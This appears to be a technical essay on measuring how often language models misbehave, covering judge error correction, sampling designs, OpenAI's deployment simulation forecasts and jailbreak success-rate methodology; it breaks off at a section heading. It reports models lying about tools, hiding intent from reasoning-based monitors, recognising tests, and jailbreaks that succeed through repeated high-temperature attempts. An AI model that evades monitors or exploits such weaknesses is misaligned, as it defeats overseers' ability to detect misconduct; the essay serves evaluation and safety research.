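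When the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the correction is very sensitive to errors in the estimated specificity. If the specificity is 99.9% but the analyst estimates it at 99.91%, the corrected rate more than doubles to about 2.3 in 10,000. If the estimate is 99.89%, the corrected rate is negative. The formula subtracts the false-positive rate from the measured rate, and an error of 0.01 percentage points in the false-positive rate is as large as the true rate.

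Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance shows where the uncertainty comes from:

variance ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

Here n is the number of replies that only the model judges, m₀ is the number of harmless replies in the calibration set, and m₁ is the number of true cases in it. Suppose n is 1,000,000, m₀ is 10,000, m₁ is 100 and the true rate is 1 in 10,000 (invented figures). The middle term, which covers the uncertainty about specificity, then makes up about 99% of the variance, and the 95% margin of error is about 8 in 10,000.

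People could label a random sample of 10,000 replies and count the true cases. The standard error of the resulting rate would be about 1 in 10,000, compared with about 4 in 10,000 for the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the correction beats human counting with the same number of labels. At this true rate and a sensitivity of 80%, a judge would need a specificity above about 99.995% to meet it. They tested seven judges on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, and none met the condition even for ordinary rates. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

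Calibration sets are often far smaller than 10,000. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model correctly labelled 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The three errors on dissimilar pairs give a false-positive rate of 3.2%, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.7% to 9%. The researchers carried this uncertainty into their results by repeating the correction 10,000 times with resampled data and error rates. A set of this size can be enough to measure a rate of 30%, but not a rate of 1 in 10,000.

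Even if the judge flags none of the 10,000 harmless replies in a calibration set, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at the usual 95% confidence level, which is three times the rate the analyst wants to measure.

### Reading the flagged replies

People can remove most false alarms by reading every flagged reply. In the running example, the judge flags about 1,080 of 1,000,000 replies, and perfect readers would confirm 80 of them. The analyst can then estimate the true number of cases without knowing the judge's specificity. Dividing the 80 confirmed cases by the judge's sensitivity of 0.8 gives 100 cases, or 1 in 10,000.

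An error in sensitivity now has a limited effect on the estimate. If the true sensitivity were 60% rather than 80%, the 80 confirmed cases would imply 133 cases instead of 100. But the readers have to be accurate. If they wrongly confirmed 5% of the 1,000 false alarms, they would add 50 false cases to the 80 real ones.

Sensitivity remains hard to measure, because the 20 missed cases lie among almost 999,000 unflagged replies. A random sample of 10,000 of those replies would contain 0.2 missed cases on average. Analysts therefore usually need known examples from elsewhere, which may be easier or harder for the judge to recognise than the cases in real traffic.

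Before accepting a sudden increase in Pinterest's measured rate, Dobi and colleagues rerun the judge on the same posts and have experts review the flagged posts that most influence the result.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, corrects the measured rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of the replies, and the analyst measures how far the judge's rate in that sample differs from the human rate. The estimate is

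judge's rate in all replies − (judge's rate in the sample − human rate in the sample).

Suppose the judge flags 12% of 100,000 replies. In a random sample of 500 of those replies, it flags 13% and people flag 10%. The judge's rate is 3 percentage points too high in the sample, so the estimate for all 100,000 is 12% − 3% = 9%.

A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human rate and gives the judge an adjustable weight, λ:

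human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in all replies − judge's rate in the sample).

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge. The analyst chooses the λ that minimises the variance, so a poor judge gets little weight.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena. They used three pairs of models with 414 to 494 comparisons each, and treated 10% of the votes as the labelled sample. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals had these average widths, where 1 would span every possible rate:

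| Method | Width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 0.27–0.30 |
| PPI | 0.35–0.44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |

The PPI++ intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should, whereas intervals around the raw rate never contained it for some combinations of judge and models. The true rates in this test were all close to 50%, and those in Chen and colleagues' simulations ranged from 10% to 90%, so neither test covers rare behaviours.

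For the judge in the running example, the best weight in PPI++ would be only about 0.07, even with unlimited judged replies. The variance would be about 6% lower than with human labels alone. PPI++ avoids the huge errors of the Rogan–Gladen correction at low rates, but with this judge it saves almost no human labelling.

PPI also depends on how analysts choose the labelled sample. Lee and colleagues simulated a true rate of 50% in the test data and between 25% and 75% in the labelled data. The PPI estimate was biased whenever the two rates differed, but the Rogan–Gladen correction was not, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. Analysts studying rare behaviours often make the rates differ by adding known bad replies to the labelled set so that it contains some true cases. If half the labelled replies in the running example were true cases, plain PPI would give a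 rate of about 10% instead of 0.01%. Analysts can avoid this error by recording each reply's chance of selection and weighting the reply accordingly.

### Comparing models

A judge may make different mistakes with different models. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of replies could raise the share of harmful replies that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. If a judge's sensitivity fell from 80% to 56% with a new model, it would flag 30% fewer true cases even if the new model showed the behaviour just as often.

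*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting for a judge's errors can make a comparison between two models less accurate. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw scores from one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that assumed the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap.

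The cause was a large difference in Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals, and stating whether the models share a calibration set. These checks are useful but not enough for rare behaviours. The judge in the running example has a J of 0.80, yet more than 90% of its flags are false.

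### Judging intent

For some behaviours, such as deception and sabotage, the judge must decide what the model knew or was trying to do, as well as what its reply contains. A misalignment classifier, for example, is a model that reads records of AI agents at work and flags those in which an agent knowingly broke its developer's rules.

Suppose an agent writes code with a security hole. If its notes describe the hole as a way to escape its restrictions, most readers will call the act deliberate. Without such notes, the hole could be deliberate or a mistake caused by lack of skill, and the record alone may not show which.

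This makes sensitivity especially hard to test. If a monitor is meant to stop an agent from leaking data, testers can search for attacks that leak data without being flagged. Each one is a clear failure of the monitor, because testers can check whether data leaked. With a classifier of intent, they have no such outcome to check. Testers who alter a record until the classifier no longer flags it tend to remove the evidence of intent, and human readers may then no longer agree that the record shows any.

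Developers can read the flagged records to find out what share show the behaviour, but they can't read all the rest. To estimate sensitivity they need known cases, and every source of known cases has a weakness. Incidents from real use include only those that somebody noticed. Staged scenarios produce real model behaviour, but in unusual circumstances. Artificial records can cover behaviour that nobody has seen, but they may not resemble real records. A sensitivity of 80% measured on known cases like these may not hold in ordinary traffic.

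One way around the problem is to count actions instead of motives. A developer could count how often an agent changes the program that scores its work after being told not to. Two judges can agree on whether this happened, although the count doesn't distinguish deliberate violations from misunderstandings.

### Judges that rely on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a judge can use this text as evidence of intent. But some developers hide the reasoning from outsiders, and a model may leave its reasons out. Heidari and colleagues, for example, found that models rarely mentioned a test, even when their internal activity distinguished test prompts from real ones.

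A judge that relies on the model's stated motive may record a fall in misbehaviour when the model has only become less likely to state it. In an invented example, a model commits 100 deliberate violations and states its motive in 60 of them. The judge catches 90% of those 60 and 10% of the other 40, or 58 in total. A later version also commits 100 violations but states its motive in only 20. At the same detection rates, the judge catches 18 of those 20 and 8 of the other 80, or 26 in total. The recorded count falls by more than half, although the model commits as many violations as before.

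Developers can look for this effect by judging the same records once with the reasoning visible and once with it hidden. In the example, the judge would catch about 10 violations in each version with the reasoning hidden, so the apparent improvement would disappear. The count with hidden reasoning misses nine in ten violations, but it doesn't depend on how openly the model writes about its motives.

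## Counting in logged and replayed conversations

Once a developer has a judge, it can estimate the rate in use by drawing conversations at random from its logs, judging each one and dividing the number of cases by the number of conversations. This method is called direct, naive or Monte Carlo sampling. The estimate is right on average and requires no assumptions about what users do. But rare behaviours need very large samples, because the precision depends on how many cases the sample contains.

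A rate estimated from k rare cases has a relative standard error of about 1/√k. With 100 cases, the 95% margin of error is about 20% of the estimate. In the earlier invented example, where the chatbot's true rate is 6 per 100,000 conversations, the developer would have to judge about 1.7 million conversations to find 100 cases. The calculations below assume a perfect judge unless stated otherwise.

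### Finding no cases

Suppose a developer judges n conversations and finds nothing. The true rate, p, may still be above zero. Each conversation is free of the behaviour with probability 1 − p, so the chance that n independent conversations are all free of it is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

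n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n.

If 200,000 conversations contain no cases, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the rate of 3/200,000, or 1.5 per 100,000. A chatbot with 10 million conversations could still produce 150 cases. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) use the rule in reverse in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, noting that a behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations.

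The rule requires independent draws. If the 200,000 items are messages from 20,000 conversations, and the behaviour tends to fill a whole conversation or be absent from it, the sample gives little more information than 20,000 independent draws, and the bound is closer to 15 per 100,000. The bound also rises if the judge misses some cases. With a sensitivity of 80%, finding nothing in 200,000 conversations gives a bound of about 1.9 per 100,000 instead of 1.5.

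### Exact intervals

The usual textbook interval for a rate is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This works badly for small counts. With one case the lower limit is negative, and with none the interval has no width, as if the developer had proved that the rate was zero.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934, avoids both problems by using the exact binomial probabilities. For k cases in n draws, its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer cases would turn up 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which k or more would. The table gives the results for a sample of 200,000.

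| Cases found | Estimate per 100,000 | Exact 95% interval per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.3 to 4.4 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.4 to 9.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 41 to 61 |

The upper limit for zero cases is 1.8 here, compared with 1.5 under the rule of three, because the rule puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side. Exact intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, and usually more often, so they are slightly wider than necessary. With one case, the upper limit is about 200 times the lower limit. A developer who finds one case one month and three the next has no good evidence that the true rate has changed.

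### Two-stage sampling

A developer can find more cases for the same effort by first running a filter that takes little compute over all its conversations. It then carefully grades a larger share of the flagged conversations than of the rest. In a hypothetical example, the filter flags 10,000 of 1,000,000 conversations.

| Group | Conversations | Graded | Cases found | Each case stands for | Estimated cases |
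|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 60 | 10 | 600 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 198 | 198 |

The graders read one in 10 of the flagged conversations, so each case they find there stands for 10. They read one in 198 of the others, so the single case they find there stands for 198. The total is 798 cases, or about 80 per 100,000 conversations.

That single case accounts for a quarter of the estimate and nearly 90% of its variance. The standard error is about 75 cases for the flagged group and 198 for the unflagged group. The exact interval runs from about 460 to 770 cases for the flagged group, and from 5 to about 1,100 for the unflagged group, where graders found one case in 5,000 conversations. The estimate would have been 60 per 100,000 if the graders had happened to miss that conversation, and 100 if they had drawn one more like it.

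Even if the unflagged sample had contained no cases, the rule of three implies that the 990,000 unflagged conversations could still have contained about 594, almost as many as the filter caught. A developer who grades only flagged conversations can't detect these missed cases.

Two-stage sampling is still better than direct sampling here. If the graders read 6,000 conversations drawn at random, they would find about five cases, and the standard error would be about 365 cases instead of 212. They would have to read nearly 18,000 to match the two-stage result. Changing the split between the two groups would hardly help, because 1,000 and 5,000 is already close to the best split for these rates. To reduce the error much further, the developer would need either more grading or a filter that misses fewer cases.

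The weights are essential. The graders found 61 cases in 6,000 conversations, an unweighted rate of 1%, which is nearly 13 times the weighted estimate. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long-running real conversations, has one set of messages drawn in proportion to the traffic and another selected because they depend on something far back in the conversation. It computes rates for the traffic from the first set only. A rate pooled across both sets would describe neither the traffic nor the selected messages.

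### Sampling by risk score

A filter that gives each item a score allows finer control than one that only says yes or no. Pinterest uses such scores to choose posts for its daily measurements. As Dobi and colleagues describe it, the chance of drawing a post is proportional to

C × (s + ε),

where C is the number of times users saw the post that day, s is its risk score, and ε is a small positive number. Because ε is above zero, even a post with a very low score can enter the sample. Posts that have no score yet receive the day's median. The estimate then divides each post's contribution by its chance of selection, so a risky post is more likely to be drawn but counts for less.

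Because the scores never serve as labels, poor scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. Pinterest measures the share of views that went to violating posts. This share correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, so neither figure could replace the other.

Relying too heavily on the scores can let a single post dominate the result, because a violating post with a very low score gets a very large weight. Dobi and colleagues therefore track the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals the real sample size when all weights are equal and falls as they become more uneven.

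In the two-stage example, the effective sample size is about 5,100 out of 6,000. This looks adequate even though one case accounts for most of the uncertainty, because the formula doesn't depend on which conversations turned out to be cases. Pinterest also tracks the number of violations found and flags results that depend on a few heavily weighted ones. The second check would have caught this problem.

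### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Logs show how the current model behaves, but a developer also wants to know how the next one will behave. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation to predict this. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* sets out five steps.

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and discard the rest.
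2. The new model writes the next reply, in software meant to resemble the live product.
3. An automatic audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kind to their list, fix the grading instructions for each category and count how often it occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

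The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four models reason before answering. Of the 20 categories the researchers tracked, eleven cover forbidden or harmful content, such as help with violent crime, and most of the others cover dishonest conduct, such as inventing the results of a web search.

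The sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, business accounts, access through other companies' software and any conversation with an attached file. If people who press a model for forbidden answers use temporary chats or refuse permission more often than other users, the sample underrepresents them.

### Accuracy of the forecasts

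OpenAI registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the release. It revised them afterwards, once it had made the simulation more realistic but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. The table shows six of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
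| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across the releases it studied, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while presenting the step as a search. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

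A much simpler forecast, which assumed that each behaviour would be as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2, did about as well on average. Based on the published rates for the 20 categories, its median error was also a factor of about 1.5, and its largest was a factor of about 5. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but the registered statistical test found no overall advantage for it.

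The simulation was clearly useful for predicting lying about tools, which became three times as common. It was more accurate than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But that comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be off by at least that factor in each of those categories. A developer can't tell before release which categories will change that much.

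The researchers also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates over three releases, calculated on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation probably reflects large, lasting differences in rates between categories. Fabricated facts were far more common than extremist content in both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so even a crude forecast would put them in the right order.

Some of the errors may be due to small counts. The forecast for extremist content was 1.3 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 4.6. If the forecast came from about 200,000 replies, it rested on two or three cases, and the exact interval for three cases reaches 4.4 per 100,000. To compare such rates as ratios without dividing by zero, the researchers add half a case to each count and one reply to each total. No cases in 200,000 replies then becomes 0.25 per 100,000, which isn't evidence that the behaviour exists.

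### Sources of error

A forecast can fail because the simulated product differs from the real one, or because users send the new model different messages. The OpenAI researchers separated these causes by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The messages and the model were the same as in real use, so any difference in rates came from the simulation. They then compared this replay with GPT-5.4's replies to older GPT-5.2 conversations, which isolated the effect of the change in messages.

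The simulation caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate the replies, which differed from the live system and which they have since changed. That explanation fits calculator hacking, which depends on how the browser tool works, but a new forecast would have to confirm it.

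Traffic also changes while a model is in use. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week within one model's release than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during those weeks. The researchers conclude that very recent conversations may give better forecasts than a sample spread over a whole release.

Replays are harder when the model acts through tools. An agent may edit files or send requests over a network, and an untested model can't safely repeat those actions on live systems. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of its employees' coding agents. The imitator could consult the original record, the code as it was at the time and a collection of past tool responses. A third model was then shown a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It chose the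 simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitator didn't have these aids, the figure was 11.6%.

### Test recognition in replayed conversations

Since a replayed conversation begins with real messages, the model has fewer signs that it is being tested. When GPT-5.2 classified conversations as real use or tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with almost all of the material from conventional tests. In most of the real conversations it mislabelled, users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

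The model also rarely mentioned a test in its written reasoning, doing so in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. A comment under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that tool errors and other unexpected events prompt such remarks in real use.

These results come from GPT-5.2 continuing its own conversations. A new model would continue another model's conversations and might notice that the earlier replies are unlike its own. The comparison can't measure how often that happens. For a behaviour as rare as 1 in 100,000, recognising even a small share of replays could affect the estimate if the model recognised mainly the suspicious ones.

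### A version for outside researchers

Outside researchers can't access ChatGPT's logs, but they can replay public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll, both at OpenAI, tested this with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users shared these chats in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll drew about 100,000 conversations, had five newer OpenAI models each write a new final reply, and compared the results with the rates in ChatGPT traffic.

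For the three models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would show less of a behaviour, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Across all five models, 95% of the rates estimated from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real ones. These estimates are accurate enough to distinguish a behaviour that appears in one reply in 1,000 from one that appears in one in 100,000, but often not to tell whether a new model is better than the last.

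WildChat was least useful for the six categories most closely connected with tools and long tasks, where errors were about 37 times as large as in the remaining categories. Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning, so Sheahan and Carroll also tried hiding it from the judge. The average error for dishonest conduct rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

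About 67% of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting, so the dataset has little sustained questioning. Its users also knew that their chats would be made public.

### Limits for behaviour under sustained questioning

OpenAI states that its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Even at that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no cases. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 90% chance of finding none.

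Discovering an unknown behaviour takes more cases than estimating a known one. For GPT-5.4, the researchers assumed that their audit would detect any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared in at least 10 of about 700,000 conversations. They allowed for up to 10 new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each. The exact binomial calculation gives a threshold of 2.86 per 100,000, or 20 expected cases. The rule of three would give 0.43 per 100,000 for the same sample, because it requires only one case to appear. The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, but it could have missed one that occurred at a rate of 2 per 100,000.

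Most of the conversations in a random replay are also ordinary ones. In the earlier invented example, users questioned the model persistently in 0.2% of conversations, and the behaviour appeared in 3% of those. If the developer replayed one message from each of 200,000 conversations, only about 400 of the messages would come from conversations with persistent questioning. The developer would find at most 12 cases among them, and probably fewer, because many of the messages would come too early in the conversation for the behaviour to appear.

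Long conversations pose a further problem, because the new model writes only one reply and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a behaviour appears only if a model gives way to its user at three successive turns. The old model gives way 1% of the time at each turn and the new model 10%. In real use, the new model would show the behaviour in

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 1,000

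conversations of this kind. In a replay of the third turn, the old model has to have given way twice already, so the rate is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1 in 100,000.

The forecast is 100 times too low. If the new model gave way only 0.1% of the time, the forecast would be 100 times too high, because the old model's lapses would put it in situations it would almost never have reached by itself. Replaying also keeps the users' messages fixed. Someone who gave up after the old model refused might have continued with a more compliant one, and the log doesn't show what they would have written.

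In preliminary experiments, the OpenAI researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. They aimed to forecast rates over all traffic, where ordinary conversations dominate, so this is weak evidence about behaviours that need sustained questioning. They propose sampling risky conversations more heavily in future and using weights to correct for it. A filter for long, hostile conversations would then supply more cases, as the filter does in the two-stage example, but the old model would still have written the earlier replies.

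### Prevalence in live traffic

Three sets of published figures show what developers currently measure in real conversations. Each uses a different denominator and method of detection.

| Source | Traffic | Denominator | Detection | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | ChatGPT | Weekly users, and messages | Automatic detection of signs in conversations | Possible psychosis or mania: 0.07% of users, 0.01% of messages |
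| Sharma and colleagues | Claude.ai consumers, 12–19 December 2025 | Conversations | One model screens, a stronger one grades | Severe potential to distort beliefs: 0.076% |
| *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* | ChatGPT with GPT-5.4, 12–26 March 2026 | Model replies | A model grades one reply per conversation | Reinforcing delusions or mania: 0.005% |

OpenAI warned that its figures from October 2025 could change substantially as its definitions and methods improved, and that detecting a useful share of the true cases means accepting some false alarms. The categories also overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. The Decoder multiplied the percentages by about 800 million weekly users and got 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million each for suicidal signs and emotional dependence.

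In the first row of the table, signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 10 of every 100,000 messages. In the last row, GPT-5.4 reinforced delusions or mania in about 5 of every 100,000 replies. Dividing the second figure by the first doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often the model reinforces delusions or mania when a user shows such signs, because the figures are five months apart and cover different models and users. The second category also includes paranoid beliefs, which the first may have left out. To measure this rate, a developer would have to grade the replies in the same conversations where it found the signs.

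*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), in the middle row, is the most detailed of the three studies. The researchers examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for what they call disempowerment potential, which is a conversation's potential to distort a user's beliefs or value judgments, or to lead the user to act against their own values. A belief-distorting conversation counted as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. Anthropic reports severe rates of about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

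The researchers first used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to remove conversations with no real relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. In a validation test, the screening model kept almost 90% of the conversations that contained moderate or severe signs of any kind, so the published rates are probably somewhat low. The correction would be small, about a tenth, but it is valid only if the validation conversations resemble the traffic. Grading a random sample of the discarded conversations in the same way would test whether the screening model missed more in the traffic than in the validation test.

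With 1.5 million conversations, sampling error is minor. A rate of 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 cases, with a margin of error of about 6% of that rate. The researchers used Wilson intervals, which are more reliable at low rates than intervals from the textbook formula and usually a little narrower than exact ones. They account only for sampling error, not for mistakes by the two models.

Those mistakes could be larger. Opus 4.5's grade was within one level of the human grade more than 95% of the time, but that includes any moderate cases it graded as severe. About 1 in 245 conversations had moderate potential to distort beliefs, more than five times as many as had severe potential. If the model graded 5% of the moderate cases as severe (an invented figure), they would make up more than a quarter of the severe count.

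An average can also hide large differences between topics. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of the traffic.

Opus graded whole conversations, so the study could also detect gradual drift. The researchers grouped the belief-distorting conversations by pattern, and in most groups the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Users usually encouraged it by asking for confirmation and building on each answer. Sincere users apply this kind of pressure over many turns, and a tester trying to make the model fail might never think to try it.

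The study provides much less information about deliberate attacks. The screening step also removed conversations where users showed malicious intent, because the researchers didn't think Claude should empower people to pursue harmful goals. That is sensible for a study of disempowerment, but it excludes many of the conversations where adversarial probing would occur.

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied trends using conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate or severe potential became more common in these conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic cautions that people tend to rate conversations that stand out, so very good and very bad ones are probably over-represented. The rise could also reflect a change in who gives ratings. Unlike in two-stage sampling, each conversation's chance of selection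 is unknown, so weighting the rated conversations cannot give the rate in ordinary use.

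## Measuring by sustained questioning

A random sample of real traffic contains few conversations in which anyone presses the model, and a replay reuses questions that users wrote for an older model. Testers can avoid both problems by questioning the new model themselves over several turns. But because they choose the questions, the rate under probing depends on their procedure as well as on the model. Other people can interpret the rate only if the testers fix the procedure in advance and record everything they try.

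### From search to measurement

Much adversarial testing is free search, in which a tester tries whatever seems promising, changes direction after each reply and stops when something works. One confirmed success proves that the model can show the behaviour, and the developer can then study it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use an "existence proof" and add that it can reveal problems nobody had thought of. But free search doesn't give a rate, because nobody has defined what counts as an attempt or recorded how many attempts failed.

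To measure a rate, testers write a protocol before they start. They list their goals, which are the behaviours or forbidden requests they will pursue, and fix the model version, its settings and the person or program that asks the questions. They set a budget, such as 10 turns per conversation and 20 conversations per goal. They also decide whether a tester may go back and reword an earlier turn, and set a rule for when to stop.

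The stopping rule can change the result considerably. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a tester who stops at the first success and reports one success divided by the number of attempts will on average report

−p × ln(p) / (1 − p).

If testers stop at the first success and estimate the rate as 1 divided by the number of attempts, their estimates average about 4.7% when the true rate is 1%. A success on the third attempt gives an estimate of 33%, and the low estimates from long runs of failures don't offset such high ones. Fixing the number of attempts in advance removes the bias. Testers can also stop after r successes, where r is at least 2, and divide r − 1 by the number of attempts minus 1. Five successes in 401 attempts then give 4/400, or 1%.

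Unrecorded attempts cause a similar error. If 8 of 400 conversations bring out the behaviour, the rate is 2%. But a tester who abandons 300 of them as unpromising and leaves them out of the count will report 8%.

### How extra attempts raise the success rate

The share of successful attempts is usually called the attack success rate. In many studies, however, it is the share of goals that the tester reached at least once. If each attempt at a goal succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

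1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 1%, this is about 10% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and 98% for 392.

Chouldechova and colleagues take the number 392 from a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which are methods for getting around a model's refusals. The newer method had a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat, and the established one had 31%. For each request, the newer method drew eight replies under each of 49 settings and kept the most harmful-looking of the 392, while the established method drew only one reply. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method works better.

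To separate the effect of the settings from that of the number of attempts, Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 replies to each of 100 harmful requests under every setting, using two Llama 2 models. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, more requests moved from a success probability near zero to a small one, while others became less likely to succeed. The average barely changed, but even a small success probability accumulates over repeated attempts.

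For this reason, putting the average single-attempt rate into the formula does not reliably give the rate for many attempts. The invented figures below are for two models with the same average. Every request to model A succeeds 2% of the time, while for model B, 2% of requests always succeed and the rest never do.

| Attempts per request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
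| 50 | 64% | 2% |

Real models lie somewhere between these extremes. Reporting both the single-attempt rate and the rate for the full budget lets readers see roughly where.

Repetition alone can also work nearly as well as elaborate attacks. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 undisguised requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier evaluation with about 50 attempts, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point difference is weak evidence that the jailbreak works better than repetition. A new attack should have to outperform plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

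### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues consider a comparison meaningful when two conditions hold: the quantities being measured are comparable, and each measured rate is a valid estimate of its quantity. They define the quantity by a criterion for success, a distribution of goals and the conditions of the attack, such as the budget. Comparing at least one success in 392 attempts with success on the first attempt fails the first condition, much like comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

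The second condition can fail when the goals don't clearly violate policy. The earlier evaluation presented its 160 requests as violations of AI companies' policies, but one was a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two acceptable. The success rates above 80% that the earlier evaluation reported in that category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are therefore poor evidence that those models were unsafe.

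It can also fail because the judge makes different mistakes with different models, even if its overall accuracy is the same for each. In a constructed example, two models each give harmful replies half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

Even a well-matched comparison can be less precise than it looks. If testers make 50 attempts at each of 100 goals, the 5,000 conversations are not independent, because attempts at the same goal tend to succeed or fail together. A confidence interval that treats them as independent will usually be too narrow. Testers can avoid this by resampling whole goals, with all their attempts.

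### Turns as time to failure

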